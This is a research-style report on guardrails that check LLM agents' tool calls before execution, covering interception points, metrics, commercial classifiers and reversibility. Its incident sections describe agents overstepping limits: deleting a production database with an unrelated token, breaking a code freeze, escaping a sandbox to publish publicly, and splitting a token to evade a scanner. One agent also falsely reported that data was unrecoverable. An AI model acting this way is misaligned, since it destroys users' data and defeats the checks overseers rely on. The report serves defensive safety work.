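# Guardrails that check the actions of LLM agents before execution: predicting risk and preventing irreversible harm

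## How an agent's tool call is intercepted before it runs

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task by choosing actions for other software to carry out, such as editing a file, querying a database or clicking a button on a web page. Each action is a tool call, a structured request to run a function. A pre-execution guardrail is a component outside the agent that checks a proposed tool call before it runs and can stop it. Guardrails are useful because some calls do irreversible damage. Agents have already deleted production databases, including one at the software company PocketOS, and *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) cites other reports, including an attempt to wipe a user's entire system.

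### The agent loop

Nearly every agent runs the same loop. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and the sequence of observations and actions so far, known as the run's trajectory. The model replies with text that includes a tool call. The harness runs the tool, adds its output to the trajectory and queries the model again, until the task is complete or the budget runs out.

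Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) gives the example of a server that offers a tool named "get_weather", with a description and one required argument, a location. The model writes the tool's name and the argument "New York", and the software sends both to the server, which returns a line of text reporting 72°F and partly cloudy weather. A call to a tool that deletes a customer's account would have the same form. In either case, the model has produced only text, and nothing outside the agent changes until other software acts on it, so a guardrail can check the call before it takes effect.

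The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard first published by Anthropic in 2024, defines the format of these messages so that agents and tools from different makers can work together. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work between a host (the application the user runs), clients inside the host, and servers that offer the tools. Each client connects to one server. The host keeps the full conversation and enforces consent and security rules, while a server receives only the context it needs. A check in the host can therefore compare a call with what the user asked for, which a check in the database server usually cannot do. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced that the July 2026 version removed protocol sessions, so each request is now sent independently. This makes requests easy to route and inspect, but a request does not include the steps that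 led up to it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves most of the checking to application developers. Its specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a tool call. Tools may carry annotations, which are optional descriptions of their behaviour. Clients must treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a malicious tool can be labelled harmless.

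### Where a check can sit

The interception point closest to the model is a hook in the agent client. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs user-supplied programs at fixed points in its loop, including one after the model has written a call and before the call runs. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the agent proposes "rm -rf /tmp/build", which deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. The hook mechanism checks first that the tool is the shell and then that the command is a deletion. Both are true, so a short script runs, finds "rm -rf" in the text and returns a denial with a reason. Claude Code drops the call, reports the reason and continues the run. If the script had found nothing, it would have exited without output, and the call would still have been subject to the ordinary permission rules.

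The script in this example only matches a string, so it would block the deletion of both a disposable build folder and a folder of irreplaceable records. A hook can draw finer distinctions when its handler is a web service, a prompt to another model, or a second agent that inspects files before it answers. Anthropic warns that the filter that decides whether a hook runs is best-effort, and advises users to put absolute prohibitions in the permission system instead.

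A second option is a proxy, or gateway, between the harness and the tool servers. It reads each request in transit, so an organisation can apply one policy to many agents without altering any of them. The service that holds the data can also check requests at its own API (the interface through which other programs use it). The service can look up who owns each record, and the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, advises tool servers to verify ownership on every call, since an agent can present a shopping-cart number without having a right to the cart. But the service cannot easily determine whether the user wanted the change, because a mistaken deletion with valid credentials looks the same as an intended one.

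Actions can also be intercepted below all of these layers, in the operating system. AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel built for software-engineering agents, intercepts system calls, the requests a running program makes to the kernel to open a file, start a process or use the network. The kernel waits for AgentBouncer's decision. If AgentBouncer refuses, the operation fails with a permission error and the agent receives a note about the refusal. Fixed rules and stored decisions settle the common cases, and an LLM judges the rest by how necessary and how safe the operation is for the current task. The less necessary the operation, the more certain the LLM must be that it is safe. For agents that operate a browser, the corresponding place to intercept actions is the software that turns model output into clicks. A check there needs the page as well as the click, because the effect of clicking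 "Confirm" depends on the page.

### What the check cannot inspect

A tool call describes an action, but the description can leave out most of what will happen. If the call runs a script, a guardrail that reads only the call has the script's name but not its contents. Joos and Pradel illustrate the problem with a tool that validates a code patch, as described, but also deletes a system file. The request, the call and the output all look ordinary, and two guardrails that judged the trajectory let the call through. Another refused 31 of 39 harmless calls, so the agent never reached the harmful one. A monitor of system events recognised the deletion and killed the process, but only after the file was gone. AgentBouncer blocked only the deletion, and the agent finished its task. This is a single constructed case, chosen by AgentBouncer's developers, but any check that reads an action's description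 and not its effects faces the same difficulty.

A guardrail also cannot judge from a call's credentials how much harm the call could do. A request to delete a storage volume may contain an identifier and an access token, and neither shows whether the volume holds test data or the only copy of a company's records. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that a tool server uses its own credentials to act for many callers. It recommends limiting tokens to what the tools need and separating write access from read access. Combinations of tools are also hard to judge, because a guardrail attached to one server does not check calls to the others. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) observe in a March post on tool annotations that users routinely mix tools from several servers, so the risk depends on the whole session.

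*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) describes a trade-off between checking tool calls at a gateway and monitoring the agent from the kernel. A gateway can read a tool request in full. Kernel-level monitoring observes nearly everything the agent's processes do, but it records no message contents and also picks up unrelated programs. AgentBouncer restores some of the missing context by giving its LLM judge the task, the tool call and the agent's stated rationale alongside each system call.

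Placement also limits which actions a guardrail can judge. Toyoda and colleagues list fifteen routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and work out which of them each of eight arrangements would check. A gateway checks only what passes through it, and a hook checks only what the harness dispatches as a tool call. By their analysis, five of the fifteen routes escape every arrangement above the kernel. They tested only four of the routes in their runs, so most of these results rest on reasoning about designs. It still seems safe to conclude that a guardrail could catch every harmful call it received and leave an agent free to do harm by a route it does not cover. Operators can close such routes, for example by blocking network connections that bypass the gateway, but this is separate from improving the guardrail's judgment.

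A guardrail's verdict can also become wrong before the action runs. Suppose a guardrail approves the deletion of a folder because the folder is empty, and a colleague saves a file there before the deletion runs. Programmers call this the time-of-check to time-of-use problem. Asking a person for approval makes it worse, since the answer may take an hour. The MCP guidance on stateful tools has the server check the caller's authorisation again on every call, so at least that part of the judgment is made at the moment of execution. AgentBouncer instead reuses an earlier decision when the same request recurs within a run, which saves time but assumes that an operation that was safe earlier is still safe.

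### Four possible verdicts

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, state the decision problem compactly. At step t of a run the guardrail receives

xₜ = (e, Hₜ, aₜ)

where e is the task instruction, Hₜ is the history of observations and actions up to that point, and aₜ is the action the agent now proposes. The guardrail is a function G that maps xₜ to a decision. DreamGuard has three decisions available: pass, hold and block. Other systems add a fourth, revise.

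A guardrail can pass a call, which lets it run, or block it. It can also hold the call, usually to ask a person, or return it to the agent for revision with a reason. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures with its own guardrails, the reason might be that a required user ID is missing. The agent then changes its plan and tries again. After a set number of attempts, the guardrail blocks the call permanently and alerts a person with the full history. A guardrail can also rewrite the call itself, which Anthropic's toolkit for building agents supports. This avoids sending the call back to the model, but the call that runs is no longer the one the model wrote.

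*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, suggests basing the guardrail's decision on whether the tool is authorised, whether the user intended the action, whether the arguments are well formed and come from trustworthy sources, and whether the action breaks a policy. *MAS-Guard* (2026) concentrates on intent, and one of its checks is whether the user's request and the context support an action that does more than read data.

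Intent is often the hardest part to establish. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to delete all log files in a directory, which doesn't specify whether to include subdirectories or hidden files, or what counts as a log file. Checking the resulting command can't answer these questions, because the user has not yet settled them. The proposed shell, also called NaSh, saves old versions of local files so that the user can restore them, but it asks before any call to an external service, since such calls are hard to isolate or reverse. Whether an action can be undone therefore affects whether the shell lets it pass or asks the user first. Questions also burden the user, so NaSh is designed to batch them where it can. In one data-analysis example, a single prompt would cover four external calls.

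Older chatbot guardrails, such as Llama Guard, sort prompts and replies into categories of harmful content. An agent guardrail has to judge what a tool call would do to a particular system. *CARE* (2026), a study of checks on shell commands, notes that a model that refuses a request in text may not refuse it when using tools.

### Reactive and predictive guardrails

Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. Each step is routine office work, but together the steps make a confidential document public. This is a long-horizon risk, in which harm builds up over several steps that each look harmless alone. An immediate hazard, such as deleting the only copy of a file, causes harm as soon as the action runs.

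A reactive guardrail judges the proposed action as it looks now. When the agent asks for the public link, a guardrail that reads only the call may well allow it. One that also reads the history can detect that the file was internal and refuse, but it is still reactive. Lin and colleagues use "proactive" both for systems that track the trajectory and for systems that look ahead, but a guardrail is strictly predictive only if it forecasts the action's consequences and judges that forecast. Such a guardrail could object when the agent moves the file, because a single click could then expose a confidential document.

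A world model predicts how an action will change the state of the environment. It can be an LLM that describes the next state in words or, as in DreamGuard, a small network that computes a numerical summary of it. An accurate prediction may still be useless for safety. For example, "The file will appear in the shared folder" omits the fact that the file is confidential. Developers therefore train or prompt risk-aware world models to keep the information that separates dangerous outcomes from harmless ones.

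Earlier intervention may not be better. Most files that people move to a shared folder never get a public link, so a guardrail that intervenes at the move will often interrupt a harmless action. The file is disclosed only when the link is created, and a reactive guardrail that recognises the risk at that step prevents the same harm with less interference. Prediction has a clearer advantage when an early step is already hard to reverse, or when the final step happens through a channel the guardrail does not check. It also adds two ways to fail, since the forecast can be wrong and the guardrail can reach a verdict that does not take a correct forecast into account. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* that most evaluations report only whether the run ended safely, which does not show whether prediction contributed to the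 outcome.

### Measuring a guardrail

The detection rate, also called recall or safety rate, is the share of harmful actions or runs that a guardrail stops or flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it stops or flags. Both rates depend heavily on the unit counted, actions or runs. Lin and colleagues count runs and treat a run as flagged if the guardrail intervenes at any step, so longer runs have more chances for a false alarm.

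Error rates per call and per run can differ greatly. Joos and Pradel report that 0.25% of benign tool calls failed under AgentBouncer. If such failures were independent, a run of 39 harmless calls would have about a 9% chance of at least one (1 − 0.9975³⁹). At an error rate of 2% per call, the chance would be about 55%. Counting by the run can also make a detector look better than it is, because a harmful run counts as detected even if the alarm flags the wrong step or comes after the damage.

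Task completion is the share of runs in which the agent finishes what the user asked for. It can't be predicted from the false-alarm rate alone, because an agent may find another way after a refusal or give up. In runs without an attack, agents completed 72.94% of their tasks with AgentBouncer and 71.47% without a guardrail, which is best read as no measurable loss.

Researchers obtain these figures in two ways. In a recorded-run test, the guardrail scores past trajectories. Every guardrail receives the same inputs, and the test measures how well its verdicts match the labels, but it cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal. In a live test, the guardrail checks actions while the agent runs, usually with simulated tools. The agent responds to the verdicts, so the result depends on both the agent and the guardrail.

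Lin and colleagues tested guardrails on recorded runs and on live agents, and used the name "safety rate" in both tests. In the live test of 100 cases, 48 of them unsafe, an agent with no guardrail had a safety rate of 18.75%, so the live figure must include cases in which the agent did no harm even though nothing was there to stop it. PolicyGuard flagged 85.1% of the unsafe recorded runs in the ASSE-Security benchmark, more than any other guardrail they compared. In the live test, which drew its cases from the same benchmark, PolicyGuard's safety rate was 50%, and three other guardrails did better.

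## Reports from deployed agents: destructive incidents and the checks products run

Incident reports describe what agents have done with real credentials on real systems. The people who write them usually have a stake in the story, so the most useful incidents are those with more than one first-hand account. One example is the deletion at PocketOS, which makes booking and fleet software for car-rental firms. The founder and the infrastructure provider both published accounts within days.

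### The PocketOS deletion

*An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's production database on Friday 24 April 2026. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and set out to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of disk storage on which PocketOS's provider, Railway, keeps a customer's database. The deletion required an access token, so the agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent used it to send Railway's API a single "volumeDelete" request with the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the whole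 deletion took nine seconds.

Deleting the volume also deleted its backups, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume does this. The newest other copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at the rental firms to collect cars, but the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

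Crane and Railway agree that the token could do far more than its purpose required, but they disagree about why. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed and that this one had access to the whole account, but he concedes that the token creation process made the broad one the easy choice. Both can be partly right. Abdelwahab lists workspace tokens and project tokens, and a project token can be restricted to one environment. A token restricted to staging would have prevented this deletion. But he lists no ordinary token that covers only domain changes, which is what Crane wanted. The nearest option he gives is OAuth, a sign-in system meant for third-party applications.

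Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, quotes Crane's announcement on Sunday that Railway's chief executive had restored the data within 30 minutes of learning of the problem. Abdelwahab confirms that the customer has all its data. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site whether or not a customer sets up backups, and the API command had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Crane's account of the loss on Saturday was therefore accurate as far as PocketOS could tell, but wrong about whether Railway could recover the data. The recovery came too late to prevent Saturday's disruption to the rental firms.

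Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes recoverable for 48 hours, but its API did not. After the incident, Railway extended this delay to the API and also delayed the deletion of backups. Railway had known about the gap before the incident. When another customer lost a volume on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* that the API command deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window covers only the dashboard. PocketOS's recovery also does not mean that Railway can reverse every database loss. A customer who had wiped tables from inside a database later asked for the same recovery in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The reply was that Railway keeps snapshots in case a volume is deleted, and that this was a very different case.

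The earliest warning a guardrail could have caught was the search for a token. An agent that fails to log in and then searches unrelated files for other credentials has already gone beyond its task, even though it hasn't damaged anything yet. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident at the company that began almost the same way, when an agent hit an authentication error and started searching configuration files for other tokens. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code has a rule against this.

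Only some kinds of check would have stopped the deletion. The script in Claude Code's documentation that looks for "rm -rf" would have let the request through. A rule that matched "volumeDelete" would have blocked it, but someone would have had to anticipate that command. A gateway for MCP traffic would not have received the request, because the agent sent it as an ordinary web request from the command line. Railway ran an MCP server with short-lived tokens and a consent screen where users choose which projects an agent can reach, but the agent bypassed that server.

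A guardrail that compared the request with the task could have refused it, since nobody had asked for a volume to be deleted. To predict how much harm the deletion would do, it would also have had to look up the volume's ID. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but this one fits the sequence of calls. A predictive guardrail with the same information as the agent could also have predicted that the deletion would affect only staging, and approved it.

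The provider's delay would have worked without any judgment about intent. Railway also had a feature called Guardrails at the time, but it would not have applied because its two policies restricted public domains and network proxies.

### Replit: the agent was wrong about recovery

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr. Jack Vanlightly writes on his software blog that Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent not to touch anything. After the deletion the agent told Lemkin that the data was gone for good and a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data. According to eWeek's *Claude Wiped a Database in 9 Seconds After ‘Guessing Instead Of Verifying’*, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident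 "unacceptable" and said that the data had been restored. Both accounts are second-hand, so the exact commands are less certain than in the PocketOS case.

A simple check outside the model could have enforced Lemkin's freeze, for example by withdrawing the agent's permission to write to the production database until he lifted the freeze. He had already said that nothing should change, so the check would not have had to work out what he wanted or estimate the damage. It had to be outside the model because an instruction in a prompt only influences the model's output, and the database will carry out any command that arrives with valid credentials.

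PocketOS's agent underestimated how far a deletion would reach, and Replit's agent told its user that a recoverable loss was permanent. A guardrail that relies on an agent's judgment of whether an action can be undone could therefore be wrong in either direction. The platform that holds the data is a better source, because exact restoration depends on what the platform saved beforehand, and an agent often has no access to that information. However, PocketOS's experience suggests that even the platform's dashboard can mislead.

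### A publication that could not be withdrawn

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an incident in which the harm could not be reversed. It involved a model that OpenAI was using internally and that was trained to work alone for very long periods. Staff had set the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and the model found a better way to lower the learning rate during training. Its instructions were to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest's instructions tell entrants to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and the model followed those instead.

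The model was running in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to block outside access, so it spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and published the submission. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leaked idea was harmless to the public, and OpenAI might have published it anyway, but leaking a customer list or an unpatched security flaw in the same way would have been serious.

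A guardrail that received the final upload and knew of the Slack-only instruction could have blocked the upload by comparing the two. The conflict with the contest's rules complicates the case a little, but the company's instruction was specific and should have taken precedence. However, the upload went through a hole in the sandbox, so a check attached to the approved route might never have received it. The preceding hour of attempts to get through the sandbox was easier to detect, since earlier models had given up when their own attempts failed.

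OpenAI gives a second example from the same model. It was trying to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server, and a scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and joined them when the program ran, so the whole token never reached the scanner. It wrote in its reasoning and in its comments to the user that it did this to avoid detection. In this case a check caught the first attempt, and the agent learned from the refusal what to avoid on the next one.

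These reports can't show how often agents cause such harm, because nobody has published the number of comparable runs in which an agent had production credentials and did nothing wrong. Dramatic losses also attract attention (Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views by the time Leib wrote), while an agent that deletes an unimportant folder rarely makes the news. The incidents do show that each kind of failure happens with capable models in ordinary commercial setups. This justifies a check, but doesn't show what share of incidents the check would prevent.

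### Permission prompts and command rules

The simplest check in current products is a permission prompt. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asks before it acts outside a sandbox. A prompt can work only if the user reads it. Anthropic found that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

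Most of the commands are harmless and should be approved, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. This gap may mean that users pay more attention to plans, but they can also reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to danger, so the two rates don't reliably show how attention differs.

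A better test should include commands that a careful person would refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them they were in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran if the tester approved it. Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode, Anthropic's model-based alternative to the prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused 6 that auto mode allowed.

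In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The usual explanation for results like these is approval fatigue, meaning that people who answer many prompts stop paying attention. Fatigue can explain only part of the failure, since even fresh testers missed roughly five in six dangerous commands. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have cared less because the code and the computer were not their own. A developer with a live customer database might read more carefully, but the effect would have to be very large to make up for so many missed commands. The experiment is still the strongest published evidence that a prompt alone is a poor safeguard.

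People who tire of prompts also write rules to avoid them. A command rule allows or denies calls that match a pattern, such as every command that begins with "git status". By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule that allows shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% of these rules allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere that the user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off altogether.

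OpenAI saw similar habits among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off. So a product's strictest setting can give weak protection in practice if users respond by turning it off. This is the main argument for replacing approval prompts with an automated reviewer, even one that makes mistakes.

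### Model classifiers: how auto mode works

Auto mode lets most of Claude Code's actions run without a model checking them. Tools that only read or search are on a fixed list and run immediately. Edits to files inside the project folder also run unchecked because the user can review them through version control, but this safeguard is incomplete, since version control can restore only committed work. A classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. When auto mode starts, Claude Code also suspends the user's broadest permission rules, which would otherwise let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

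When Anthropic first described the classifier, it was a separate copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6. It first gives a yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the answer is to block, it reviews the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. Its instructions cover what a command would actually do, including any script the agent has written and is about to run, and whether the user authorised the command. More than twenty default rules list what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage, disabling logs or changing shared resources that the agent did not create.

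Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's own prose and the results that tools return. The prose could contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had already agreed, and the tool results could contain hostile instructions from a web page. In Anthropic's tests, the extra text also made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, in which an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user wanted. Without this text, however, the classifier cannot always determine where a detail came from. If an agent deletes "job abc123", for example, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

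Anthropic published error rates for each stage, counted by action:

| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all of the false alarms but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. The 17% miss rate for overeager actions, the figure most relevant to PocketOS, is based on only 52 cases and is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. These cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the test excludes actions that nobody noticed.

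In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history. The classifier identifies the force-push as destructive but treats the request as permission. Predicting the consequences more accurately would not fix this error, because the classifier misjudged what the user had authorised.

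Other errors do come from missing information about the environment. Anthropic has since given the classifier some of that information. Before a command that discards uncommitted work, the classifier now receives the repository's status, and before code leaves the machine, it receives a note on whether the destination is public or private. These lookups retrieve present facts and don't simulate the future, but they let the classifier work out what the command would destroy or expose. A similar lookup of the volume's ID would have been useful at PocketOS.

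A blocked agent receives the reason and an instruction not to work around the block. It can then look for a safer route, so a false alarm usually requires only one retry. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks a person, or ends the run if no one is available.

### What outside tests add

Anthropic commissioned two outside evaluations of auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding runs, and Anthropic used a set of the successful ones to strengthen the classifier. On a second set that Anthropic had no access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the old one had caught. Across both sets combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Including attacks that Anthropic had not seen makes the evidence of improvement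 more credible than a test on familiar examples would. The attacks were also more malicious than anything an agent would be likely to do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use.

The other evaluation, by Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which hostile text on a web page or in a file redirects the agent. Across 72 scenarios, each run ten times, no attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's classifier prevents attacks, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of them without it. With permission checks off, their average attack success rate was 0.09%, or about two successful attacks if that figure covers the same three models.

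The result for OpenAI's product is better evidence of how much a reviewer can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded in 137 of 720 attempts (19.03%) with full access and in 42 of 720 (5.83%) with Auto-review, OpenAI's automated reviewer. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, and a competitor paid for the evaluation, so it is a poor basis for ranking the two companies. These problems affect the comparison within Codex less, because the same model faced the same attacks in both settings.

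Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent stress test with a less favourable result. In 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios about server administration, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of the missed actions changed the system through edits to project files, which skip the classifier. This does not refute Anthropic's 17% miss rate, because the report is second-hand and the test was built around unclear permissions. But it suggests that the miss rate depends heavily on how the test's designers choose the cases and whether they count harmful actions that never reach the classifier.

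### Codex and the sandbox boundary

In Codex's Auto-review mode, by contrast, a second agent reviews only requests to go beyond the first agent's default limits. Within those limits, the first agent can read files, edit within a chosen folder and run local commands without interruption, but it has no network access. The reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking in April 2026, considers what the user wanted and how much harm the action could do. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the product's documentation, adds that the mode works only if the user's settings allow approval requests, which the "never" setting does not.

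Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them, and the other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. The agent would therefore have interrupted a person 3 times, compared with 720 times under manual approval. The company describes these numbers as illustrative, and they don't include how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

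The deletion at PocketOS needed a network connection, so under the default settings it would have gone to this reviewer. Destructive commands that stay inside the permitted folder run without its review. This arrangement avoids many unnecessary reviews, but how safe it is depends on whether the sandbox contains anything the user can't do without.

For its formal evaluation, OpenAI measured false alarms on real actions that users had approved. The reviewer approved 99.1% of these actions. The remaining 0.9% may overstate the false-alarm rate, because some of those refusals were probably correct if users approve dangerous commands as readily as Anthropic's testers did. The same reviewer's approval rate rises to 99.93% when OpenAI also counts every action in the sandbox as approved.

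The detection rates come from synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases in which the attacker tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. The prompt-injection rate fell to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer judged most of the additional misses not serious enough to block, and that the researchers often agreed. That may be right, but deletions are of most interest here, and the reader has to rely on the company's judgment of which ones mattered.

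Anthropic's and OpenAI's detection rates are not directly comparable. Anthropic used 52 actions from real sessions, while OpenAI generated its cases, and the two may define overeager behaviour differently. Both companies also tested their own products on cases they chose themselves, although they have been fairly open about failures. Anthropic calls its 17% figure "the honest number", and OpenAI acknowledges that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands.

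### Evidence from ordinary use

Tests on selected cases do not show whether a guardrail reduces harm in daily work. Anthropic tried to answer this using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from users who had consented to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable in severity to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

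The difference supports auto mode, but the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If auto mode changes which sessions the system flags, for instance because a blocked attempt causes an otherwise harmless session to be flagged, the percentage could fall without any reduction in harm. Users also chose their own mode, and people who approve each action by hand may be working on more delicate systems. Randomly assigning the modes would address both problems.

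Counts of blocked actions are even harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, contain at least one denial, and cites this as evidence that the classifier is useful without slowing down legitimate work. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one denial, if the errors were independent. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the classifier stops many dangerous actions at Gusto or hardly any.

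Individual cases can be more convincing. At Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent that tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (small units of a computing cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In another case, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this, and the agent asked the user what to do. This resembles the NanoGPT incident, except that a check blocked the upload. Even in these cases, the harm is only what would probably have followed, since a deletion can fail for other reasons and somebody may notice in time.

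Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, even though it found that people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. A developer who reviews one planned change to a production database is probably more careful than a tester clicking through dozens of prompts. That would reconcile the advice with the finding, but Anthropic's experiment did not test it.

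### Monitoring the whole run

After the failures with its long-running model, OpenAI paused internal access and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory as it develops. The monitor looks for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary, and it should detect patterns such as an hour of attempts to escape a sandbox. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The guardrail is reactive, but it can stop a run before the harmful step.

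The products differ more in what the reviewer reads than in how many actions it sees, since Claude Code's auto mode classifier also receives the earlier tool calls. The model that split the access token had stated its purpose in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads the reasoning could catch it. The auto mode classifier never receives that text and would have to recognise the trick from the code, but this also means an agent cannot persuade it to approve an action. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, since a model may conceal its reasons while its actions break a rule, or reveal its reasons while its actions break none.

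To test the new safeguards, OpenAI reran a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the misses low in severity. It gives no detection or false-alarm rate. It also warns that the model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a rerun, so some of the improvement could be due to chance. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, although the report might not include circumventions that the monitor missed.

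In one of the misses, many of the model's search processes were stuck and its shell commands were hanging. The model issued "kill -9 -1", which forcibly ends every process the user has permission to end on that machine. The monitor did not stop the command, but it timed out before it could execute.

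## What makes an action irreversible: definitions and tests of undo

Whether a command like "kill -9 -1" can be undone depends on what counts as undoing it. The user can restart the programs it ended, but any work those programs held only in memory is gone. A guardrail that treats irreversible actions more strictly needs a definition that settles such cases before the action runs. Researchers in automated planning, reinforcement learning and databases had developed their own definitions before LLM agents existed.

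### Definitions from planning, reinforcement learning and databases

Automated planning is the branch of AI that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal. In planning, an action a is reversible in state s if some sequence of actions π leads from the resulting state back to s:

π(a(s)) = s

*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (2021) distinguishes universal reversibility, which covers every possible state, from reversibility in a particular task, which covers only the states that can arise in that task.

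This definition counts too many actions as reversible for an agent working on a real system. Deleting a report counts as reversible because a sequence of actions that restores it exists in principle, which is to type it again word for word. But nobody can do that without a record of what the report contained.

The cost of a reversal can also be uncertain. An airline may refund a cancelled ticket in full or keep most of the fare. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) sets a budget for the reversal. An action is reversible in the weak sense if the budget covers the best-case cost, and in the strong sense if it covers the worst case. If cancelling could cost either $20 or $300, a $50 budget makes the booking reversible only in the weak sense. A guardrail should normally use the strong sense, since the agent can't choose which outcome it gets.

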